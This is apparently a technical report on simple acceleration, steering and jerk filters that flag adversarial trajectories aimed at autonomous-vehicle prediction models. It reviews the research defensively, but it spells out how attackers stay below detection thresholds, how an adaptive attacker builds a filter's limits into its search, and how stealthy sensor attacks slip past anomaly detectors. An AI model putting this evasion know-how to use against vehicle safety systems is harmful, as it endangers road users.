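# Detecting Adversarial Trajectories in Autonomous Driving with Simple Checks on Acceleration, Steering and Jerk

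## What the filter checks and where it sits

A self-driving car has to plan around moving vehicles, so its software forecasts each nearby vehicle's motion over the next few seconds. This step, called trajectory prediction, uses the vehicle's recent trajectory, which is its positions sampled at fixed intervals. The planner then uses the forecast to choose the car's own path and speed. Security researchers have shown that small, deliberate changes to another vehicle's trajectory can make the forecast badly wrong. A plausibility filter is a lightweight defence against this. It is a rule that runs while the car drives and flags a trajectory whose acceleration, steering or jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) looks impossible or abnormal.

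Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a typical attack. A car drives straight ahead in the lane beside the self-driving car. Its speed and position vary slightly but it stays in its lane, yet the prediction model outputs a path that cuts in front of the self-driving car. The planner brakes for a lane change that never happens, and on a highway the vehicle behind may hit the self-driving car. The group reproduced the braking in a simulator with Apollo 6.0, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu.

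### From the sensors to the planner

Apollo's main modules are perception, prediction, planning and control, arranged in a chain that most driving software shares in some form. The documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, describes perception and prediction, the stages relevant here, in more detail. Detection finds the position, heading and velocity of each vehicle or pedestrian in each frame. Tracking links the detections across frames. Prediction extends each track into the future.

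A trajectory first exists at the tracking stage. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* gives each object an ID and estimates its velocity with an extended Kalman filter, which combines a motion model's forecast with each new measurement. The tracker also has gates that prevent it from matching a detection to a track if, for instance, the two are too far apart. This is a crude plausibility test on position, but its purpose is to avoid confusing two cars, and it sets no explicit limit on acceleration or jerk.

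A filter on other vehicles' motion belongs directly after tracking, where it can compare frames and catch bad input before the prediction model uses it. A filter inside the prediction module would not protect some planners, because they bypass prediction. For example, Autoware's diffusion planner, a learned planner, takes tracked objects, which Autoware's *Perception* page lists as a separate output from predicted objects.

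Driving software already contains checks similar to this filter, but they serve a different purpose. Autoware's *Trajectory Checker* tests the self-driving car's own planned trajectory before the software publishes it. It computes lateral acceleration as v²κ, where v is speed and κ (kappa) is curvature, one divided by the turning radius. It also limits longitudinal acceleration, lateral jerk, steering angle and steering rate. The default limits are loose, at 9.8 m/s² for both lateral and longitudinal acceleration and 2 per metre for curvature, which is a turning radius of half a metre. No ordinary car can turn that tightly, so the curvature limit will catch little besides corrupted output. When a plan fails, an older edition of Autoware's *Planning Validator* can publish it anyway, stop publishing, or publish the last valid plan. The validator still runs in Autoware 2.0 when the learned planner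 makes the trajectory.

None of this helps much in the lane-change case. A firm stop within the limits is a valid plan. The problem is the forecast that prompted it, and a check on the car's own output doesn't examine the other vehicle's motion.

### Recovering acceleration and steering from positions

A track holds positions, but a driver controls a car through the pedals and steering wheel. The filter therefore has to calculate the control states, longitudinal acceleration a and curvature κ, from the track. Curvature stands in for steering because, in the usual simplified model of a car, front wheels turned by an angle δ give a curvature of tan δ divided by the wheelbase.

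Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) use a simple vehicle model for this. Over each time step Δt, the speed v, the heading θ and the position (x, y) change as follows:

v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t) Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t) κ(t) Δt

x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t+1) cos θ(t+1) Δt

y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t+1) sin θ(t+1) Δt

Running the first two lines backwards recovers the control states:

a(t) = (v(t+1) − v(t)) / Δt

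κ(t) = (θ(t+1) − θ(t)) / (v(t) Δt)

If the data contain only positions, speed is the distance between consecutive positions divided by Δt, and heading is the direction from one position to the next. Suppose a tracker reports a car every 0.1 s at (0, 0), (1.00, 0) and (2.02, 0.01), in metres. The car's speed is 10 m/s over the first interval and about 10.2 m/s over the second, so a is about 2 m/s². Its heading turns by roughly 0.0098 radians, and dividing by 10 m/s × 0.1 s gives a curvature of 0.0098 per metre, a bend with a radius of about 100 m. Calculating acceleration or curvature therefore takes three positions, and calculating jerk takes four.

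The curvature formula can fail at low speeds. If a car stops and then reverses, its positions alone suggest that it spun half a turn on the spot, and the formula returns an unrealistic curvature. Schumann and colleagues handle this by tracking the direction of travel and allowing negative speeds, so that reversing counts as ordinary deceleration. Dividing by v causes a related problem near standstill, where a centimetre of measurement noise can change the heading by a large angle. A practical filter would have to suspend the curvature test below some minimum speed or use a different formula there.

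A position-space attack shifts the recorded positions directly, so the resulting trajectory may not follow the model. A control-space attack makes small, bounded changes to a and κ, then runs the same model forward to compute the positions. Its trajectory follows the model by construction, so the inversion above recovers exactly the modest values that the attacker chose. Schumann and colleagues argue that position-space attacks would be easy to detect with "simple filters on control states", and they prefer control-space attacks partly for that reason, but they did not build or test such a filter. The rest of this report examines whether their claim holds, and for which attacks.

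### Four kinds of check

The simplest plausibility filter is a range check, which flags any single value outside fixed limits, such as an acceleration above some maximum or a curvature tighter than a car can steer. Lateral acceleration is speed squared times curvature (v²κ), so a sensible range check limits it as well as curvature. The limits can come from vehicle physics or from data. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at the mean plus or minus three standard deviations of speed, acceleration and jerk in each dataset. They used these bounds to constrain their attack, not as a defence, so a range check with the same limits, computed in the same way, would pass every trajectory that the attack produces.

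A jerk check tests whether the rate of change of acceleration stays within a set range. It can catch a trajectory that switches from hard braking to hard acceleration between consecutive frames, faster than a real car can respond, even when each acceleration is within the allowed range.

Zhang and colleagues' variability check computes the variance of acceleration over the whole observed history and flags the trajectory if the variance exceeds a threshold. They chose variance because their attack trajectories changed acceleration often, while most normal ones in their data were smooth. If a car's acceleration alternates between +1 and −1 m/s², every value is within any reasonable range, but the variance is 1, compared with zero for a car that accelerates steadily at 1 m/s².

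The consistency check compares reported values with values the filter derives from positions. Autoware's message format for predicted objects, for example, carries velocity and acceleration alongside position. If the positions imply 10 m/s and the velocity field contains 15 m/s, the check flags the mismatch. This only works when the two values can disagree. A tracker estimates velocity from the same detections that give it positions, so an attacker who corrupts those detections shifts both together, and the check may find no disagreement. It is more useful against tampering after the tracker, or against a sender who fills in the fields carelessly.

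All four checks take little computation. Apollo 6.0's prediction model uses two seconds of history at ten positions a second, or 20 positions per vehicle. The filter computes 19 speeds, 18 accelerations and 17 values of jerk from these, which requires a few dozen subtractions and divisions per track. It needs no access to the prediction model or knowledge of how it works. The model also doesn't have to be retrained. Zhang and colleagues gave this as their reason for trying detection, since their other defences, which added random perturbations to the training data or smoothed it, meant training the model again.

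The system must still act on a flag. Zhang and colleagues smoothed only the flagged trajectories, replacing each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Other designs could drop the track or switch to more cautious driving, but dropping it is risky because the flagged object may well be a real car.

### Who produces the false motion

An attacker can drive a real car along a crafted path. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker picks a stretch of time a few seconds ahead, forecasts where the surrounding traffic will be, computes a trajectory that maximises the victim's prediction error, and has software drive the car exactly along it. Computing the trajectory requires either the internal parameters of the victim's prediction model or the ability to query the model and read its output. Because the car really makes these movements, a range check set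 at cars' physical limits should never flag them, except through measurement noise, and only a check tuned to ordinary driving might catch them.

The attacker can instead falsify what the victim's sensors or software report. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys many ways to do this, including sending fake signals to a sensor, disturbing a few camera frames so that the tracker goes wrong for much longer, and intercepting camera images before the operating system processes them. A falsified trajectory need not obey physics, so a car can appear to jump sideways by half a metre in a tenth of a second. A range check should work best on jumps like this. The attacker may also have imprecise control over the trajectory, since a disturbance to the camera image must first pass through detection and tracking.

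The remaining route is to send false messages. Some vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading by radio, and others can use these reports to detect vehicles their own sensors can't see. A dishonest sender chooses every number in the message and can make them consistent with one another. Autoware's documented perception interface takes only traffic light states from outside messages, so this attacker matters for cars that also accept reported motion.

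Any of these attackers may also know the filter. An adaptive attacker optimises the attack to pass it, for example by adding the filter's limits to the search constraints. This is easy when the filter is just a few published thresholds.

### Drivable, normal and harmless

Understanding the filter requires distinguishing three properties that discussions of "realistic" attacks often conflate. A trajectory is drivable if a real vehicle could follow it. It is within normal driving if its control states stay in the range that ordinary drivers use. It is harmless if the self-driving car still predicts and plans safely after observing it. Acceleration, curvature and jerk help determine whether a trajectory is drivable or normal, but they do not measure harm.

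Zechel, Streiter and colleagues (2019), in *Assumptions of Lateral Acceleration Behavior Limits for Prediction Tasks in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that drivers rarely come close to the lateral acceleration that physics allows, and they propose that prediction software consider a smaller, "natural" interval. If a filter's limit is near the physical maximum, an attacker can drive much more aggressively than ordinary traffic and still pass, but if the limit is near everyday values, the filter will flag a driver who swerves around a child, which is a trajectory the planner must not ignore.

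A car can cause harm while moving normally. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, used a vehicle dynamics model to build attack trajectories that made a self-driving car leave the road or hit other vehicles in simulation. Schumann and colleagues went further and hid the collision from the prediction model. They slightly altered the control states in recordings of human drivers turning left in front of an oncoming self-driving car, so that the two cars would collide while the model still forecast a safe pass. With these changes, the average acceleration and curvature stayed close to those of ordinary driving in the recordings. From here on, a physically plausible attack means one like this, which a real vehicle could drive and whose control states lie within the range of normal driving.

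### Measuring detection and damage

The true positive rate is the share of attack trajectories that the filter flags, and the miss rate is the share it does not flag. The false positive rate is the share of normal trajectories it flags. Tightening a threshold never lowers the true or false positive rate, so a true positive rate is of little use without the false positive rate at the same threshold. *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) uses "miss rate" differently, to mean the share of predictions whose endpoint is more than a set distance from the true endpoint.

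Damage to the forecast has its own measures. If ŷ(t) is the predicted position and y(t) the actual one at each of T future steps, then the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖

FDE = ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖

A forecast that is off by 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m over four steps has an ADE of 1.25 m and an FDE of 2.0 m. For models that output many possible futures, Schumann and colleagues average over all of them.

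Neither number gives the direction of the error. A forecast two metres too far ahead has the same ADE as one two metres too far to the left, but only the second looks like a lane change. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear. They took half a lane width, about 1.85 m in their data, as the point where an error probably changes what the self-driving car does.

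The "actual" future in these formulas can also be doubtful. Many attacks alter only a vehicle's past and then compare the new forecast with the originally recorded future. Schumann and colleagues object that the altered car might no longer be able to follow that future trajectory, in which case part of the measured error is an artefact. They therefore constrain the future trajectory as well, and their displacement errors are much lower. Miss rates also call for caution, because they count every undetected attack equally, including those that barely change the forecast.

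## Calculating what limits on acceleration, steering and jerk can rule out

A filter's limits determine how far an attacker can move a trajectory without being flagged, and a few lines of algebra give that distance before any experiment. The figures below are this report's own calculations except where a source is cited.

### One shifted position

Take a car driving at constant speed, so that its acceleration is zero, and shift one of its recorded positions by a distance d. The filter calculates acceleration from three consecutive positions: it adds the outer two, subtracts twice the middle one and divides by Δt². The shift therefore produces an apparent acceleration of 2d/Δt² at that point and d/Δt², in the opposite direction, at each neighbour. Jerk takes one more difference and peaks at 3d/Δt³. For a shift of half a metre, this gives:

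| Positions per second | Acceleration at the shifted point | Acceleration at its neighbours | Peak jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 m/s² | 50 m/s² | 1,500 m/s³ |
| 5 | 25 m/s² | 12.5 m/s² | 188 m/s³ |
| 2 | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 12 m/s³ |

With ten positions a second, the attack produces an acceleration of 100 m/s², about ten times gravity, which any range check would flag. With two positions a second, the same attack produces 4 m/s², an ordinary value for firm braking.

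Zhang and colleagues report that most prediction models use between 2 and 10 positions a second. Apollo uses 10, but of the three traffic datasets in their experiments, Apolloscape and nuScenes have 2 and NGSIM has 5. An attack that passes a filter on a 2 Hz dataset may fail the same filter in a car that samples at 10 Hz, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the sampling rate.

Coarse sampling also hides real manoeuvres. The acceleration calculated from three positions is a weighted average of the true acceleration over the two surrounding time steps, so a shorter burst comes out smaller than it was. Suppose a car moves half a metre sideways in half a second and back in the next half second, with no sideways speed at the start, the turning point or the end. Its acceleration must reach at least 8 m/s², but two positions a second show only 4 m/s². Sampling at 2 Hz can therefore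 miss a motion that breaks the limits between samples, though it never flags one that stays within them at every instant. The filter should run on the tracker's full output, before the software thins it for the prediction model.

Faster sampling also amplifies measurement noise. By the same formulas, a one-centimetre error at 10 Hz looks like 2 m/s² of acceleration and 30 m/s³ of jerk. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) tested the feasibility of predicted paths on curvature alone, because speed, acceleration and turning rate cannot be estimated accurately from discrete predicted positions.

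### The same half metre, spread over time

An extra acceleration a, held for a time T, moves a car ½aT² from where it would otherwise have been. Schumann and colleagues gave their prediction model 1.2 s of history. Over that time, an extra 0.5 m/s² moves the car 0.36 m and an extra 2 m/s² moves it 1.44 m. Moving it half a metre takes only 0.69 m/s² and produces no abnormal values along the way, whereas shifting a single position by half a metre at 10 Hz implies an acceleration of 100 m/s².

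The variability check doesn't help either, since a constant extra acceleration adds nothing to the variance. If the attacker wants to finish at the original speed, however, the car must speed up for half the time and slow down for the other half, which halves the displacement to 0.18 m or 0.72 m. If the car was otherwise driving steadily, this also adds 0.25 or 4 m²/s⁴ to its acceleration variance, making the attack easier to detect.

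The 2 m/s² figure is the largest change in acceleration that Schumann and colleagues allowed their attack to make at any step. They also kept the altered car within 0.9 m of its recorded path so that it would stay in its lane. An attack using the full 2 m/s² would reach that distance after 0.95 s. A filter cannot enforce a limit of this kind, because it would have to compare the altered trajectory with the original, and in traffic it receives only one trajectory.

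Displacement grows with the square of time, so an attacker can shift the trajectory further when the history is longer. Over Apollo's two-second history, the same two accelerations produce shifts of 1 m and 4 m. Looser limits allow even larger shifts. *Waymax* (2023), a simulator for self-driving research, in effect applies a range check, marking a vehicle's motion as infeasible if acceleration exceeds 6 m/s² or curvature exceeds 0.3 per metre. These limits come from fitting the vehicle model to recorded driving. An acceleration of 6 m/s² moves a car 4.3 m in 1.2 s and 12 m in two seconds.

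### What a jerk limit adds

At 10 Hz, switching from braking at 4 m/s² to accelerating at 4 m/s² between consecutive values produces a jerk of 80 m/s³, far above every jerk limit in the table below. An attacker avoids this by building up the acceleration gradually. Under a jerk limit J, reaching an acceleration a takes a/J seconds, which reduces the final displacement about as much as starting a/(2J) seconds later would. With a limit of 3.9 m/s³, the 1.44 m displacement falls to 0.91 m and the 0.36 m displacement only to 0.32 m.

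The table gives the limits that Zhang and colleagues derived from their three datasets for motion along the direction of travel. It also gives the largest shift that passes both limits when the attacker moves a single position, and the largest displacement from a gradual change over 1.2 s. Both calculations assume that the car was otherwise driving at constant speed.

| Dataset | Acceleration limit | Jerk limit | One position, at the dataset's own rate | One position, at 10 Hz | Gradual change over 1.2 s |
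|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | 9.9 m/s² | 16.8 m/s³ | 70 cm | 6 mm | 4.2 m |
| nuScenes | 2.55 m/s² | 3.9 m/s³ | 16 cm | 1 mm | 1.0 m |
| NGSIM | 1.46 m/s² | 1.96 m/s³ | 5 mm | 0.7 mm | 0.53 m |

At 10 Hz, the jerk limit allows a single position to shift by only a few millimetres. Ordinary measurement errors are larger than that, so the limit is too strict to use on raw positions. But even the tightest pair of limits, from highway traffic in NGSIM, lets an attacker gradually move the car by half a metre over 1.2 s.

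### Steering limits depend on speed

A car has a minimum turning radius. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) calculates 4.79 m for its test vehicle, a curvature of 0.21 per metre, and *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* gives 4.5 to 6 m for a regular sedan. Published checks allow tighter turns than these. *Waymax* allows a curvature of up to 0.3 per metre, a radius of 3.3 m, and *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* allows a radius as small as 3 m.

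Such a limit catches a sudden sideways jump at a high sampling rate. If a car travels at 10 m/s and one of its positions is shifted half a metre sideways, the recovered curvature peaks at about 0.8 per metre at 10 Hz. At 2 Hz, the same shift gives 0.04 per metre, which is a gentle bend with a radius of 25 m.

A curvature limit on its own says little about a fast car, because lateral acceleration is v²κ and so quadruples when the speed doubles:

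| Curvature | Lateral acceleration at 5 m/s | Lateral acceleration at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per metre | 1.25 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 0.2 per metre | 5 m/s² | 20 m/s² |
| 0.3 per metre | 7.5 m/s² | 30 m/s² |

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), a check that only limits curvature κ to 0.3 per metre would accept a turn with a lateral acceleration, v²κ, of about three times gravity, so the filter also needs a limit on v²κ. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) provides one possible value. It compared the simple vehicle model with a more detailed one and found the simple model valid while lateral acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is gravity. On a dry road, with μ close to 1, that is about 4.9 m/s². Above this limit, the path still has a well-defined curvature, but it can no longer be used to calculate the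 angle of the front wheels.

With that limit in place, the largest permitted curvature is 0.2 per metre at 5 m/s and 0.05 per metre at 10 m/s. The steering's physical maximum is close to the first value, so steering geometry restricts the attacker below roughly 5 m/s and the lateral acceleration limit does so at higher speeds.

This still leaves an attack considerable room. Schumann and colleagues let their attack change curvature by up to 0.05 per metre. A car that was driving straight and holds this curvature for 1.2 s moves 0.9 m to the side at 5 m/s and 3.5 m, about the width of a lane, at 10 m/s. At 5 m/s, the lateral acceleration is only 1.25 m/s². Limits drawn from ordinary driving reduce the possible sideways movement, but under Zhang and colleagues' limits for Apolloscape, 1.9 m/s² for lateral acceleration and 3.2 m/s³ for lateral jerk, a car can still move 0.8 m sideways in 1.2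 s.

### Curvature near standstill

At low speed, the two positions used to compute the heading are close together, so a small position error causes a large heading error, which dividing by v then magnifies. If one position is off to the side by e, the curvature error is about 2e/(vΔt)², so halving the speed quadruples the error.

An error of one centimetre at 10 Hz produces a false curvature of 0.02 per metre at 10 m/s, 0.08 at 5 m/s and 2 at 1 m/s, which is a turning radius of half a metre. Below about 2.6 m/s, the error alone exceeds the *Waymax* limit of 0.3 per metre, so a filter that applied the limit at all speeds would flag many cars in a queue.

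*ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated traffic, uses the same curvature limit of 0.3 per metre but sets curvature to zero whenever the current or next speed is below 0.6 m/s, to avoid unstable estimates. This cut-off may suit simulated vehicles, but it looks too low for a filter that derives heading from measured positions. At 0.6 m/s and 10 Hz, a one-centimetre position error produces a curvature of more than 5 per metre.

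Testing v²κ instead avoids the problem because the speed cancels, so the same centimetre never produces more than about 2 m/s². But this gives up the curvature test's main advantage at low speed. A car that appears to turn on a one-metre radius at 1 m/s has a lateral acceleration of only 1 m/s², which is comfortable, but no car can steer that tightly. Either solution lets someone who falsifies positions make a nearly stationary car seem to point in a new direction by moving the positions very little. This matters because the heading of a car waiting at a junction helps predict where it will go.

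### Searching inside the accepted set

These calculations are instances of a more general argument against relying on a range check:

1. A range check accepts every trajectory whose values lie within its limits, and the limits must be wide enough to admit ordinary driving.
2. An attacker can search among the accepted trajectories for one that maximises the prediction error.
3. The prediction model makes a dangerous error on at least one accepted trajectory that the attacker can produce in the traffic at hand.
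4. The filter therefore passes an attack that works.

The starting point is true by definition, though the designer chooses the size of the accepted set. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) proves a version of it for a detector that compares a measurement with a prediction. An attack escapes detection exactly when the reported value stays inside an interval around the prediction. Lowering the detector's threshold shrinks this interval, but designers can't lower it indefinitely because false alarms increase. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021), which concerns the choice of such thresholds, cites earlier work on the trade-off between the number of false alarms and the most damage an undetected attack can do.

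The search is also practical. Zhang and colleagues' method adjusts the positions to increase the prediction error, then multiplies the whole change by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that brings the trajectory back within the limits, and repeats this up to 100 times. Schumann and colleagues do much the same with acceleration and curvature. On Apolloscape, Zhang and colleagues found that a search that only queried the model, with ten candidate changes at a time, performed about as well as one that used the model's gradients. They attribute this to the small search space, since the attacker chooses only two-dimensional positions and the limits restrict those further. An attacker who doesn't know the filter's exact thresholds can use stricter ones, since a trajectory that satisfies strict limits also satisfies looser ones.

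The argument depends on whether any trajectories in the accepted set cause dangerous forecast errors, which has to be tested empirically. Suppose that changing the observed trajectory by D metres could never move the forecast by more than L × D metres. With D limited to 0.36 m and L equal to 2, the forecast would move by at most 0.72 m, well short of the 1.85 m (half a lane width) at which Zhang and colleagues expect the self-driving car's behaviour to change. The filter would then be a real defence, because it would keep D small. However, the vehicle model does not determine L, and L could be very large for a neural network.

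A useful predictor also probably can't have a small L. Real lane changes begin with a slight drift and real stops with slight braking, so a model that barely responded to such small changes would detect both late. Some error is unavoidable, because a driver who has just begun to speed up can always change their mind. After 1.2 s with an extra 2 m/s², the car is travelling 2.4 m/s faster, and a forecast that extends this speed puts it 7.2 m further ahead after three seconds. If the attacker then brakes, the forecast is wrong, but a human observer would have made the same mistake. The experiments have to test whether prediction models make much larger errors than this on motion that the filter accepts.

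Even if they do, a range check may be worth having, because it removes the sudden jumps and forces other attackers to work within limits that may weaken their attacks.

### Attacks below a detector's threshold

Control engineers have studied a similar problem, called stealthy attacks, in which false sensor readings push a machine off course without setting off its anomaly detector. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) proves a result about ε-stealthy attacks, for which no detector, simple or learned, can have a true positive rate that exceeds its false positive rate by more than ε. If ε is 0.05, a detector that flags 1% of normal data can flag at most 6% of these attacks.

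The limit comes from comparing two probability distributions, P for the readings in normal operation and Q for the readings under attack. For any detector,

miss rate + false positive rate ≥ 1 − TV(Q, P)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. If the attacker can keep TV at or below ε, the attack is ε-stealthy, and better detection software won't change that.

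One theorem describes a system in which the attacker makes the sensors report the true state minus a small offset that grows according to the system's own dynamics. The controller corrects the slight deviation as it would any disturbance, so the reported state stays near normal while the true state drifts away. For a linear system with a linear feedback controller, the attacker can push the true state arbitrarily far.

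The theorem has demanding assumptions. The attacker must know the system's dynamics and be able to alter both the camera images and the other sensor readings. The system must be unstable without its controller, so that small deviations grow on their own. The camera-based estimate of the state must have a bounded error near normal operation, and the attack is nearly undetectable only when that error is small. More accurate perception therefore makes the attack harder to detect. Khazraei and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable.

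The theorem concerns a machine's control of its own motion, so it doesn't transfer directly to forecasts of other vehicles, where no controller returns the false readings to normal, but the inequality does. If attack trajectories were distributed exactly like ordinary ones, no filter that examines only the trajectory could tell them apart, however many quantities it computed. An attack on a prediction model has to differ at least slightly from ordinary driving to have an effect, and the size of that difference limits how well a filter could detect it.

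Experiments on vehicles and other control systems suggest that the theory describes a practical risk. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) reports an attack that displaced a simulated lane-keeping car by 1.25 m while each of seven monitors raised an alarm at most 2.4% of the time. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (Umsonst and Sandberg, 2021) reports that stealthy attacks on an experimental setup came close to the theoretical worst-case damage for one type of controller. For another type, which accumulates past errors, the attacker was slower and needed perfect knowledge of the controller's state to stay hidden.

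Umsonst and Sandberg also found that attacks did less damage under detectors with internal dynamics, whose output depends on earlier readings as well as the current one. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) reaches a compatible conclusion, that a detector with a single cut-off cannot constrain the attacker by itself and defenders need combinations of detectors or modified ones. These findings support using checks on the whole history, such as the variability check, alongside limits on single values in a plausibility filter.

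A filter that adds up acceleration over time in effect limits the change in speed, but it still has to allow ordinary braking. A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² for 1.2 s changes speed by 2.4 m/s, so the filter must allow at least that much. An attacker who uses the same allowance can still move the car by 1.44 m.

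## Tests of detectors on adversarial trajectories

The calculations don't show how large the forecast errors are on motion that a range check accepts, or whether a check on the whole history catches attacks that pass the range check. Zhang and colleagues measured both experimentally in 2022. Most later studies use learned detectors instead of their simple rule. These studies also use different data and measures, so their results need some conversion before they can be compared.

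### The attack and its limits

The group attacked three neural networks that predict trajectories. FQA uses only positions, GRIP++ also uses heading, and Trajectron++ adds the vehicle's dynamics and, if the dataset has one, a map. The group randomly selected 100 scenarios from each of three datasets, two recorded on city streets (Apolloscape and nuScenes) and one on a highway (NGSIM).

In each scenario, the attack shifted the recorded positions of one vehicle by up to 1 m. Lanes in the data are about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m, so a car in the middle of its lane can move 1 m to either side without leaving it. The group required speed, acceleration and jerk to stay within the limits described earlier, both in the altered stretch and across three unaltered positions on each side of it, to rule out a jump where altered and unaltered positions meet. They ran the attack with six goals: maximising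 ADE, maximising FDE, and pushing the forecast left, right, forwards or backwards.

On average, ADE rose by 167% and FDE by 150%. The average deviation reached 2.03 m sideways and 3.84 m lengthwise, and 62.2% of attacks moved the forecast by more than half a lane width. For these models, then, a range check set at the attack's own limits accepts many trajectories that cause large errors.

Tighter limits reduced the damage for only some models. On NGSIM, which has the strictest limits of the three datasets, the attack raised GRIP++'s ADE by 27%, from 7.29 to 9.24 m, and FQA's by 30%. On Apolloscape, their errors rose by 262% and 138%, respectively. Trajectron++'s ADE more than quadrupled on NGSIM despite the strict limits, from 2.31 to 9.64 m. The datasets also differ in road type, sampling rate and forecast length, so the limits may not explain the whole difference.

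Even with a maximum shift of 0.2 m, attacks on Apolloscape raised average displacement error (ADE) by 86%, and 27% of them moved the forecast by more than half a lane. Attacks were less effective when one altered trajectory had to spoil every forecast over three seconds. In that case, 22% moved the forecast by more than half a lane, compared with 53.6% when the trajectory had to spoil only one forecast.

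### From a wrong forecast to a hard brake

The lane-change attack described at the start of this report shows how such errors can cause hard braking. The attacking car stays within 0.5 m of its original path, but the attack increases the forecast's sideways error from 0.18 m to 1.27 m, and the forecast then crosses the self-driving car's path. Under Apollo's planning logic, the self-driving car would brake at 12 m/s² to stop before the crossing point, which is harder than the software's configured maximum for normal driving. The error is well below the half-lane mark of 1.85 m, so attacks below that mark can still be harmful.

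Another of their cases hides a real lane change. The attacking car moves into the self-driving car's lane while the model predicts it will go straight, and the self-driving car recognises the lane change 2.5 s late. Smoothing and extra training did not help here because the attack trajectory was already smooth for most of its length. A check for unsteady acceleration would probably have had the same problem, though the group does not report its detector's output for this case.

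The simulator run with Apollo 6.0 tested the attack on complete driving software at ten positions a second, but the group tested their detectors only on recorded Apolloscape trajectories, at two positions a second.

### Two detectors based on acceleration

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors based on the unsteady acceleration of their attack trajectories. The first, the variability check, applies a threshold to the variance of acceleration. The second applies a support vector machine (SVM) to the size and direction of the acceleration. An SVM is a standard classifier that learns from labelled examples to separate two groups with the widest margin it can.

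The group fitted both detectors on normal trajectories that they had not used in the attack experiments and on abnormal ones they made by adding random perturbations. The fitting data therefore contained no optimised attacks, which makes the test fairer than one in which the designer trains the detector on the attack.

The variance threshold did better than the SVM and detected attacks on all three models about equally well. At the setting the group deployed, it detected 88% of attacks but also flagged 27% of normal trajectories. A range check using the attack's limits would have detected none of the attacks. Simple arithmetic on acceleration can therefore catch most attacks of this kind if it measures how much the values vary and not just how large they are. A later section compares the false alarm rate with the number of vehicles a car meets in traffic.

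Part of this false positive rate may come from the coarse sampling. Three seconds at two positions a second give six positions, five speeds and four values of acceleration. If those four values were independent and normally distributed, the variance estimated from them would have a standard deviation of 82% of the true variance. With the 18 values that Apollo's two-second history provides, this would fall to 34%. Real acceleration values are not independent, so the true figures will differ, but a variance estimated from four values is still imprecise.

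Variance also ignores the order of the values. An ordinary driver who drives steadily and then brakes at 2 m/s² for a red light might produce accelerations of 0, 0, −2 and −2, which have a variance of 1. A car that alternates between +1 and −1 m/s², a plausible attack, has the same variance, so no threshold on variance can separate the two. A rule that counts how often the acceleration changes sign would separate them, but the group did not test one.

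Detection also depends heavily on the size of the shift. Moving one middle position of a car at constant speed by 0.7 m, the most that the Apolloscape jerk limit allows, gives its four accelerations a variance of about 12. A shift of 0.2 m gives a variance of about 1, the same as for the braking driver. The test behind the 88% rate did not separate large shifts from small ones. This calculation suggests that the rate would be lower for attacks limited to 0.2 m, which still nearly doubled the forecast error.

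### Whether the attacker knew about the detector

Zhang and colleagues write that their attacker has full knowledge of the defence and applies it to each forecast while searching for the attack. This seems to be true only of the smoothing. They explain that the smoothing is differentiable, so the search can follow the gradient of the prediction error through it, but they describe no corresponding step for the detector. They limit the attack's speed, acceleration, jerk and distance from the original path, but not its variance. The 88% is therefore best read as the detection rate for an attacker who knew about the smoothing but did not try to avoid the detector.

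An attacker could avoid the variance check with little extra work. The search already scales down each change until the trajectory meets all the constraints, and the attacker could add the variance threshold as another constraint. Scaling a change down to zero restores the original recording, so if the original passes the check, as 73% of normal trajectories do, the search can always find a version that passes too. The miss rate for those recordings would be 100% against this adaptive attacker.

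How much damage such an attack could still do is unknown. The variance limit might restrict the attacker to changes that hardly affect the forecast, in which case the filter would have worked without flagging anything. The results for 0.2 m shifts suggest that the attack would still do considerable damage, but only a test with the variance limit in place could confirm this.

### What happened after an alarm

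Detection is only useful if the response helps. The group compared smoothing only the flagged trajectories with smoothing every trajectory and with changing how they trained the models:

| Defence | Forecast error under attack | Forecast error on normal trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth only flagged trajectories | down 12% | up 6% |
| Smooth every trajectory at run time | down 13% | up 28% |
| Train on smoothed and randomly perturbed trajectories | down 26% | up 11% |

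Smoothing only the trajectories that the detector flagged kept nearly all of the benefit of smoothing and reduced the harm to normal forecasts from 28% to 6%. But the benefit was small. On Apolloscape, the attack raised ADE to about 3.4 times its normal value, and smoothing cut that by 12%, to about three times the normal value. Most of the flagged attacks still misled the model. This is a weakness of smoothing as a response, and a planner that relied less on flagged forecasts might do better, although it would also rely less on the forecasts for more than a quarter of normal vehicles.

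Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) looked for a better form of smoothing that needs no detector. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, they ran the prediction model on 20 copies of a trajectory, with random noise added to either the positions or the control states, and averaged the forecasts. They used the control-space attack from Schumann and colleagues' 2025 study, and again did not test a simple filter against it.

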